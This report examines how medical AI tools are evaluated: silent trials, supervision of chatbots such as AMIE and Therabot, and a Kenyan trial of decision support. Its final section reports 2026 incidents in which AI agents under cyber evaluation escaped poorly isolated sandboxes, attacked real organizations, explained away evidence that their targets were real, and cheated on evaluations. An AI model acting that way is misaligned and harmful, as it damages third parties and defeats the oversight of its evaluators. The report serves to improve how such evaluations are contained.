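The protocol therefore uses medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for the patients while they take part. A trainee goes to a bed, scans a code on it and rates the patient's risk before seeing the model's estimate. The screen then shows how the estimate has changed over time. The trainee drags the latest point to where they think it should be and can type in a reason. With about 200 admissions a month, a six-month trial could cover up to 1,200 patients.

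The team could compare the model's estimates with these ratings when no recorded outcome exists. The written reasons could show which complications the model tends to miss. Because each trainee rates the risk before and after seeing the estimate, the team can also measure how far a clinician's opinion moves toward it.

That pull is a reason to treat the corrected estimates with care. Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to judge the model against them, but a trainee who has just seen a low-risk line may adjust it less than they otherwise would, which would make the model look more accurate. The first rating is a cleaner comparison, though it is still an opinion, and a trainee can miss the same warning signs as the model. The paper describes a plan and has no results yet, so it doesn't report how often either problem occurs.

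Kwong and colleagues also gave families a questionnaire after clinic visits. Of 44 respondents, 77% said that knowing whether their child would need surgery, the outcome the model was meant to predict, mattered most to them. About two-thirds supported using AI in their care. Others worried that it would replace contact with their doctor or felt they knew too little about AI.

### What published silent trials leave out

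In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) looked for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. According to the preprint's abstract, they identified 891 articles and included 75. The review later appeared in *Nature Health*.

The trials overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUC and the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition at the time, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. The trials also reported relatively little about how staff would work with the tool or whether anyone had consulted the people it would affect. Researchers did not agree on what to call these trials or what they were for, which makes the results hard to compare.

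The omission of clinical checks matters most because a tool can reproduce a database's labels very accurately even when those labels are wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the San Diego sepsis tool's false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm occurred. The study counted these alarms as errors, but a doctor might well have wanted to see those patients.

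When the review came out in February 2026, there were no formal guidelines for silent trials. Tikhomirov and colleagues called for international ones, and a co-author, Melissa McCradden, said she would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration preparing guidance through a literature review, interviews and a survey of experts. Its members prefer the term "translational trial" because they want the silent period to cover not only accuracy but also issues such as costs, legal questions and how the tool fits into daily work. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that a hospital can use the period to choose the cutoffs for its risk categories and to check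 whether the tool is fair to its own patients.

McCradden is also a co-author of both Toronto papers, so much of the case for silent trials comes from people who already run them. The kidney result is still persuasive, because anyone can see what the team would have missed without the trial. The published record may nonetheless make the tools look better than they are. McCradden calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, and a team whose model fails at that stage has little reason to write a paper about it.

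### Reactions that a silent trial cannot measure

Staff don't see the tool's output during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether doctors will ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one. It can count the alerts a nurse would receive in a shift, but it cannot show when the nurse would stop reading them. A tool could prove highly accurate in the trial and then make care worse because staff trust it too much.

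Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, used two separate studies to test their system of language-model agents, which searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, first ran it silently for three months on 884 notes. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed side effects and false alarms, it scored 0.72 for current side effects, compared with 0.92 on stored notes. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the live one also covered judgments about each side effect's cause and certainty. The system's severity grades matched human review in only 62% of notes.

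Seventeen research staff then reviewed notes with and without the system, in randomized order. With it, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and the staff's answers were more often completely correct. No one could have predicted this from the silent results, and a reader who saw only the 62% might have dropped a tool that helped people who checked its work.

Conversations are even harder to test silently, because a chatbot's later replies depend on how the patient answers its earlier ones, which the patient never sees in a silent test. A hospital could have the chatbot draft replies to real messages and compare them with what nurses sent, but that would test only one reply at a time and would not reveal harm that builds up over a long exchange.

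### When a hidden output signals danger

Suppose a tool running silently rates a child's risk of cardiac arrest as very high, but nobody at the bedside is worried. The score may be a correct warning that everyone else has missed, or one of the false alarms the trial is meant to count. If the research team says nothing and the child's heart stops, the team will have a record of the warning.

A similar situation with lower stakes arose in Taipei, where Huang and colleagues examined 11 cases in which the software had flagged a fracture that the radiologist's report did not mention. CT scans confirmed a fracture in seven of them, and in six of those the emergency doctor had missed it too. The researchers had chosen the cases partly because a CT scan was available, so seven in 11 is not an estimate of how often the software was right. The scans also gave these patients' doctors another chance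 to find the injury. Patients with a correct flag and no CT scan are more worrying. Following the approved protocol, the researchers withheld every output from the treating clinicians.

There is a good case for withholding the tool's outputs, because nobody knows at the start of a silent trial whether it works. The first kidney model would have sent an alarm about every child, and acting on alarms can mean radiation, needles or surgery. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (2026) makes a similar argument about brain scans taken for research. It rejects the idea that researchers have a duty of "easy rescue" to look for signs of disease and report them, because ruling out false positives is costly, any that remain are a burden on participants, and even a correct finding may not help the person.

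This argument is weaker for a silent trial in a hospital. The tool is already analyzing the patient's data, the patient is already under a doctor's care, and someone qualified to check the finding is usually nearby. Checking may also take little time. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran commercial software on 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals after radiologists had signed their reports. The software found 5,289 possible disagreements. A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed them all in under five hours and sent 47 back to the hospitals, whose own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant findings that the reports had missed. In one case, an X-ray reported as normal showed a lung metastasis in a patient with ovarian cancer.

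The study used old X-rays and was not a silent trial, but its numbers are useful for designing one. Sending every disagreement straight to the treating doctors would have meant about 150 messages for each confirmed finding, while sending none would have left 35 findings unreported. An independent reviewer avoided most of both problems, but spent about three seconds on each case and so may have dismissed some real findings.

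A silent trial could follow the same model. A clinician outside the care team would examine each serious disagreement and, if the danger seemed real, tell the care team what the X-ray or test result showed without mentioning the AI's score. A daily review would be fast enough for a lung nodule, but a warning of cardiac arrest is useless unless someone reads it within minutes. If a hospital keeps a clinician on duty day and night to read such warnings, it is close to using the tool in patient care.

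The intensive-care protocol has no instruction for handling a danger that the care team has missed, but it could easily include one. Trainees rate each patient before they see the model's estimate. If that rating is very high, they could alert the care team immediately without revealing the model's estimate. If they become worried only after seeing the estimate, they could examine the patient again and report what they find.

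Drug and surgical trials already have rules for emergencies in which a doctor needs hidden information. *Hypothermic oxygenated perfusion (HOPE) against cancer recurrence after liver transplantation* describes a trial in which the principal investigator or a delegate can reveal a patient's treatment group to the treating doctors through a password-protected function. If the investigator is unavailable, the doctors can phone the sponsor at any time. The system records any breach of blinding and notifies the sponsor, and the patient stays in the analysis. A silent trial could copy these rules, but if a disclosed warning leads doctors to prevent a cardiac arrest, the warning will look like a false alarm in the data. The team should mark these cases and analyze the results with and without them.

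The protocol should name the findings that justify breaking the silence, the clinician who confirms them and the time allowed, so that the decision does not depend on the conscience of whoever reads the outputs. *A Just Standard*, which also concerns brain imaging research, points out that a data scientist training a model is unlikely to have the expertise to recognize an abnormality. Leaving the choice to individual researchers would also lead to different treatment of similar patients.

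An ethics board has to approve such a rule in advance, because it allows the tool's output to affect a patient's care. The boards in Toronto and Taipei waived patients' consent partly because the trials would not change anyone's care. Harvard Medical School's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when an AI trial using their data may affect clinical decisions. A short notice would meet that standard if it said that a clinician may pass on an urgent finding, but that nobody is relying on the tool to monitor patients.

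Hiding a tool's alarms from doctors becomes harder to justify as the team gathers evidence about its accuracy. In the first week, the team can conclude little from an alarm, but after six months it may know that half of such alarms are correct. Once a tool has proved accurate, continuing to hide its alarms withholds warnings that doctors could use. The protocol should therefore set a number of cases after which the team must decide whether to repair the tool, drop it or let people start using it.

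## Supervising people while they use the tool

A silent trial cannot show how people react to a tool, so eventually the research team has to let them use it. A bad answer can then hurt someone, so a person needs to be able to step in. A safety supervisor can watch each conversation as it happens, staff can read messages soon after the tool sends them, or a clinician can consider the tool's advice before deciding on treatment. Researchers have recently tried all three arrangements with generative AI, and one company replaced live staff review with software.

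### A physician on the video call

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used live supervision to test AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who completed a text chat with AMIE between April and November 2025. Each chat took place up to five days before the patient's urgent care appointment, and the research staff sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor who would see the patient.

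A physician from the hospital watched every chat on a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven physicians did this work over the course of the study. They kept their cameras and microphones off during the chat, but the patients knew they were there. The researchers trained them to interrupt if any of these criteria was met:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
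- significant emotional distress related to the interaction with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, as judged by the supervisor from the conversation
- an explicit request from the patient to end the session

Brodeur and colleagues kept the criteria broad so that many kinds of problem would qualify. This makes sense when a physician is watching, because a physician can recognize a danger that nobody thought to list. But two supervisors could disagree about what counts as potential for clinical harm, so the number of stops is hard to compare between studies.

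As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, answering questions and correcting any mistakes AMIE had made, so the patient heard the correction before having much chance to act on the error. The doctor at the appointment was a less dependable check, because in 16 of the 60 completed surveys, doctors said they had not had a chance to review the AMIE material beforehand.

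The team paused recruitment, as planned, after a pilot of ten patients. Hospital staff read all the transcripts and other data to check that the supervision was working, and recruitment resumed with the same protocol. A pause like this tests the supervisors as well as the chatbot, because a second reader can find problems that the physician on the call missed.

No supervisor stopped a chat during the study, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient about something in the conversation. In one case, the supervisor asked further questions and ruled out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor explained which symptoms would require emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that the date of a past operation was in the future.

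The wrong date was probably harmless. The other two remarks concerned when a patient needs emergency care, which is one of the most important things a medical interview has to establish. The supervisors did not consider either case serious enough for a stop, but they thought the patient needed to hear from a doctor. A count of stops would leave out these remarks, so a study should also report every remark and correction.

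The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board, and people with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. Two of the 114 patients who started still turned out during the chat to have a concern related to pregnancy or mental health, although their charts gave a different reason for the visit. The researchers counted them as exclusions. A clinic that offered AMIE to all its patients would have to expect such cases regularly.

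Supervision also affected who took part. Patients needed a laptop or desktop to share their screen, which probably made the group younger. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits during the study were by people over 60, compared with 39% of participants who gave their age as 50 or older. Supervisors said that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. The study therefore included relatively few of the patients likely to have the most complicated conversations.

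After 50 chats, the team switched the system's underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of quality. They may be right, but the 100 chats amount to about 50 with each of two systems. Even for a single system, zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The bypass surgery trial in India has a stricter rule, requiring ethics approval for any change to its frozen model.

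### Staff who read the messages afterwards

Live supervision is impractical when a conversation can start at any hour and continue for weeks. Researchers at Dartmouth College faced this problem when testing Therabot, a generative chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 106 adults to use the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. The chatbot group could use Therabot as much as they liked for eight weeks, with daily prompts only in the first four.

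A separate model screened the conversations for signs of a crisis. When it detected one, a flashing button on the participant's screen offered a direct connection to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted them. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Hepburn in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that the model sometimes flagged people who mentioned thoughts of death but had no intention of acting on them.

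Therabot kept talking during a crisis, even if the participant ignored the button and would not answer the team's calls. Jacobson argued that ending the conversation could have serious consequences, and that people should keep something they are already willing to use. The AMIE supervisors were instructed to end the chat instead, but their patients were still on a call with a physician when it ended. A Therabot user whose chat ended at night might have been alone.

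Trained staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, such as medical advice that Therabot should not have given.

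The rate of these events depends on the denominator. About 95% of the 106 people used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot sent one reply per message, the approximate rates were as follows.

| Event | Number | Per 100 participants | Per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention for a safety concern | 15 | 14 | 1 in 1,750 |
| Correction of an inappropriate reply | 13 | 12 | 1 in 2,000 |

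The rate per participant is more useful for planning than the rate per message, which makes the problems look negligible. A health service that gave Therabot to 10,000 similar people could expect about 1,400 safety interventions and 1,200 corrections over eight weeks. These figures do not show what share of participants had a problem, because one person may have accounted for several events.

The real numbers could be higher in ordinary use. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) notes that the researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Staff also had about 26,000 replies to read and could correct only the bad ones they recognized.

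Reading replies afterwards still takes far less time than watching conversations live. At ten seconds per reply, one person could read all of Therabot's replies in about 72 hours. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 hours each, so live supervision would have taken more than 600 hours and required someone to be available day and night.

The drawback of this saving is delay, because the participant reads a bad reply before the staff do. Dartmouth reports that use rose at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night, when a prompt response from staff is hardest to arrange. A deadline for review would limit the delay. Brodeur and colleagues mention that a physician must rate each reply from Mo, the company Alan's medical chatbot, within 15 minutes.

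Even delayed review is unusual. Olisaeloka and colleagues examined 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots and found that most reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot, and none defined what counted as an adverse event. They judged Therabot's human oversight the most rigorous.

### Software in place of live review

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, tested a Woebot Health chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. In a two-week trial, they randomly assigned 81 adults to a version with generative AI and 79 to an older version that followed fixed rules. The team monitored participants for adverse events, but nobody reviewed the generated replies until the trial was over.

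Software instead checked both the users' messages and the model's replies. One program looked for language suggesting that a user intended harm, blocked any such message from reaching the language model, and offered the user a list of helplines. Another caught off-topic messages. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and further filters checked its replies before the user saw them. Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users and found no violations.

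Afterwards, two staff members reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies. They found none in which Woebot gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. There were no serious adverse events, and the team did not attribute any adverse events to the chatbot.

The staff noted four undesirable replies that broke none of these rules. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth, a user had said only that they were hungover, and Woebot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories." That could be harmful to someone with a drinking problem, but the reviewers didn't count it as a violation because their short list of forbidden behaviors didn't include encouraging someone to drink.

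Reviewers found no bad replies from Woebot, while Therabot's replies needed 13 corrections. But Woebot generated only about 27 replies per participant, about a tenth as many as Therabot. At Therabot's rate of one correction per 2,000 replies, reviewers would expect to find about one bad reply among Woebot's 2,207, so finding none is not surprising. The two teams also defined a bad reply differently. The comparison therefore cannot show that software filters are safer than staff review, although Woebot's narrower design probably gave the model fewer chances to go wrong.

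A clear advantage of the filters was that they could block a reply before anyone read it, but their follow-up was weaker. The software detected potentially concerning language at least once from 20 of the 81 people using the generative version. It offered them helplines but left them to seek help themselves, whereas Therabot's staff would have called or texted them. The company funded the trial and employed most of the authors, who also judged whether the replies were acceptable. An outside reviewer would have made the finding of zero unacceptable replies more convincing.

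### The clinician who makes the decision

Many AI tools advise a clinician rather than the patient, and the clinician can reject the advice before it affects anyone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this arrangement in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated the patients.

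The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read what the officer typed into the medical record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one, along with suggestions. Officers could follow, adapt or ignore the advice. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what they learned from the tool to later patients seen without it.

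The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants independent of the clinics phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits, without knowing which group each patient was in. Family doctors who also didn't know the patients' groups then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned hospital care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. A safety board could recommend suspending the trial.

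The phone calls are important because a clinician who misses a diagnosis usually does not know it, and the patient may go to a different clinic or stay at home. Asking officers to report their own mistakes would have missed many of these cases. The review by Naye and colleagues showed that few primary care trials look for harm this actively.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results may differ in direction partly because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The trial did not establish that the tool reduced treatment failure, though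 expert reviewers rated the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when they had used it.

There were 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths), and independent reviewers concluded that the AI had caused none of them. Such judgments are difficult when the AI only advises, because any harm also depends on a clinician's decision. Comparing the groups avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require deciding what caused each event. Among the patients in the main analysis, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to the hospital.

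These numbers are reassuring about common, serious harm but not about rare harm. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they warn that the lack of a difference is not evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths.

The trial also tested how well clinicians work as a safeguard. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert. It judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of them and mostly or definitely safe in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice clinically justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

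At most 42 of those 716 decisions could have involved unsafe advice. Since officers rarely followed the advice in full, the most likely explanation is that they often ignored sound warnings or acted on them only partly. In these cases, clinicians trusting the AI too little seems to have been a larger problem than the usual worry that they will trust it too much. Letting clinicians overrule a tool protects patients from its mistakes, but it also means that clinicians can reject correct advice.

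### When "human in the loop" is only a phrase

Medical regulators rely heavily on clinicians to catch an AI tool's errors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before using them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that this approach relies too much on individual clinicians.

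HIFA's *The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarizes a viewpoint article in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine suggests) often reduce human review to a cursory approval. The reviewer then reassures everyone without protecting the patient. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight."

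The criticism applies more to some studies than to others. The four described here differ widely on the points that Birk and colleagues want researchers to specify.

| Study | Who checks | What they see | When they can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | A physician assigned to the chat | The whole chat, live | During the chat and in the debrief | Stop the chat, question the patient, correct errors |
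| Therabot | Clinicians and researchers | Crisis alerts, and replies already sent | After the message | Call or text the participant |
| Woebot | Software, then staff | Messages and replies; staff see generated replies after the trial | Software acts before a reply appears | Software blocks text and offers helplines |
| Kenyan trial | The officer treating the patient | The patient, the record and the AI's advice | Before treatment | Follow, adapt or ignore the advice |

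Human review clearly protected some people in these studies, so it can do more than reassure. An AMIE supervisor checked for a possible emergency, and Therabot's staff corrected 13 replies that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Reviewers can help when they have the time and the means to act, which a well-funded trial can provide but a busy clinic may not.

A named reviewer with authority also needs knowledge of the system and time to assess its outputs, according to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment*. The Kenyan officers had full authority and, unlike the AI, could see the patient. But their median consultation lasted 11 minutes, in which they also had to examine the patient, write notes and choose a treatment. The tool was meant to help officers who often have no senior colleague to ask, so some of them may have lacked the expertise to judge its advice.

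Cost is the main obstacle to giving reviewers more time. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient to run, so even one extra minute of a clinician's time could cost more than the AI. AMIE's arrangement needed a physician for the whole of every chat, plus time to help patients log in and share their screens. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this is resource intensive and propose it as a gold standard for supervising chatbots. The arrangement is reasonable for a first study of 100 people, but a clinic with too few doctors cannot spare one to watch every chat.

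Software can reduce the cost by selecting conversations for staff to read. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this more realistic than reviewing every message. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed all the alerts and found that none required a phone call. That workload is manageable, but the pilot excluded people at higher risk. Staff also cannot correct a dangerous reply that the software fails to flag.

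Fatigue is harder to measure. The AMIE supervisors told interviewers that the chats mostly proceeded without their help and that they largely observed. Seven supervisors watched 100 completed chats, an average of about 14 each. A physician can probably stay alert through 14 uneventful conversations, but the study was too small to show whether the same physician would notice a subtle error in the five-hundredth.

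People's trust in an AI tool tends to grow as they use it. Patients felt more positive about AI after chatting with AMIE, and Therabot's users reported a bond with it similar to the one patients form with human therapists. This trust may help people speak openly, but it may also make them less likely to question a wrong answer. The AMIE supervisors warned that patients and clinicians could come to rely on the chatbot too much, and that a doctor might settle on its suggested diagnosis too early.

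*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, evidence, expertise and authority to do the job. It suggests setting a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and giving reviewers access to the primary evidence. A research team could also measure performance directly by mixing transcripts containing known errors into the ones that staff review, counting how many errors the staff catch, and repeating the test after several months. If staff catch nine in ten at the start and six in ten later, the team would learn that its safeguard is weakening before a missed error harms a patient.

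Supervisors can also cause harm, for example by wrongly reassuring a patient or overruling a correct warning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces the frequency and severity of harm. By that definition, a team has to count the supervisors' mistakes as well as the tool's.

### When the supervisor leaves

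A supervised trial tests the tool and its supervisor together. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, account for this by saying that supervised deployment of AMIE was feasible and conversationally safe. In one passage, Brodeur and colleagues claim more broadly that the study provides evidence that conversational AI can be safe for most urgent care complaints. The evidence supports this claim only for AI used under supervision.

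Without a supervisor, nobody would be there to stop an AMIE chat, ask the extra question about a possible emergency, or correct errors in a debrief. Patients might also challenge AMIE more often with claims they had found online, which can make a language model's answers less safe. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that being watched probably discouraged patients from doing this.

Without staff, Therabot's 15 safety concerns would have been left to the chatbot and its crisis button, and its 13 inappropriate replies would have stood uncorrected unless users noticed them. Participants with depression had an average 51% reduction in symptoms, but a team was ready to call them throughout. Staff contacted participants so few times that this probably doesn't explain much of the average improvement, though it could have made a great difference to the individuals concerned. Michael Heinz, the trial's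 first author, said in Dartmouth's account that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

The safety results from Woebot and the Kenyan trial depend less on people who leave when the study ends. Woebot's filters are part of the product and can stay in place, but someone would have to keep reading samples of its replies to catch another remark like the one about hangovers. In Kenya, the officer remains responsible for the patient after the trial, but the follow-up calls, which are the clinics' best way to learn about a missed diagnosis, would end.

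A team that wants to reduce supervision can test the replacement while the supervisor is still there. For example, a hospital might want software to flag worrying AMIE chats for a nurse instead of having a physician watch every chat. It could run the software silently during supervised chats and check whether it flags the moments when the physician speaks up. Physicians spoke up three times in 100 chats, so at that rate the hospital would need about 1,000 chats to collect 30 examples. It could then decide which events would bring the physician back before withdrawing live supervision, starting with the simplest complaints.

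## Isolating an AI agent during evaluation

A physician could watch every chat in the AMIE study because there were only 100. Agents are much harder to supervise. In a group of cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, a single run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and evaluators may repeat such a test thousands of times. Nobody can approve every step, so evaluators have to limit in advance what the agent can reach.

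### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox usually gives the agent its own computer, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). The agent can read and change only the files on that machine, and evaluators can delete the machine after the test. The agent gets only the passwords and access keys the task requires. It cannot connect to the internet or the rest of the organization's network, and it shares no services, such as databases or software stores, with staff or other tests.

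These restrictions are separate, so a sandbox can enforce one strictly and another loosely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI reported in April 2026 that, despite its countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

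Capability evaluations have the greatest need for a sandbox, because evaluators often run them with a model's usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. The models in those incidents still had their safety training but ran without the filters Anthropic puts on released models. The company says those filters would have blocked what the models did.

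Cybersecurity tests add a further risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favor models that persistently probe their surroundings and find ways around obstacles. Such a model is also more likely to find a gap in its sandbox.

### The connection nobody knew was open

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Each model had been trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network as an exercise. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had built the environment. It was supposed to have no internet connection, and the models were told in their prompts that it had none, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

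In six runs, models reached and attacked real systems while trying to complete the exercise. The most serious intrusion gave them access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

No one noticed the incidents when they happened, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic began looking for them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it began looking, and by the next day it had identified the three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organizations. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions.

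In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including one from January that involved a fourth intrusion the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Developers other than Anthropic were also affected. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. According to OpenAI (2026), the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment. When several companies use the same supplier, a single fault can expose outsiders to all of their models.

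In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behavior, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

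The July statement also cited, as an encouraging sign, an internal research model that stopped once it recognized that its target was real. In most of the reruns, that model kept going. The September results suggest that correcting false information in the prompt may not be enough, because models can also explain away accurate information that would keep them from their goal. This makes reliable isolation more important.

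### Internet access by design

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a different failure. The institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but there was no comparable barrier between them and the public.

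AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those 10 runs, or about one in five of the 43 in which AISI tested it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

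AISI noticed much sooner than Anthropic and Irregular had. The actions began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. An agent whose traffic looked ordinary could have continued for longer.

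AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant. A person outside the institute recognized the most serious attempt and refused to go along with it.

No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI. Anthropic had also run its evaluations on computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. Both organizations had protected themselves better than they had protected outsiders.

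AISI said it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning: on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such cheating, a form of reward hacking, can affect outsiders once an agent is online.

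AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how it designs them. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it said it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. The precautions therefore delayed testing in the highest-risk area by about two months, while developers were still releasing new models.

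### Who has investigated

Most public information about the incidents comes from the organizations themselves. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the environment, and AISI, which built the environment for its own test, has an interest in blaming the model. Both are more credible because they published findings against their own interests. Anthropic moved some of the blame from the environment to its models, and AISI said that its own design choices had partly enabled the behavior. The two also shared unredacted transcripts of the AISI incident and published separate analyses on the same day in October.

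METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is supposed to provide an outside review. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents at Irregular and runs for an initial eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI was also giving METR its transcripts in October. No results from either review appear to have been published by early December 2026.

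In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

### The practices for outside evaluators

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own sandboxes, agents or testing software. Outside evaluations have since resumed under these practices, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

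The first practice is to run every cyber evaluation in a hardened sandbox without internet access, unless there is a specific reason to allow it. The sandbox still needs one outside connection because the model normally runs on its developer's computers. The model receives information from the test and sends back commands through an API, a channel that lets one program use another.

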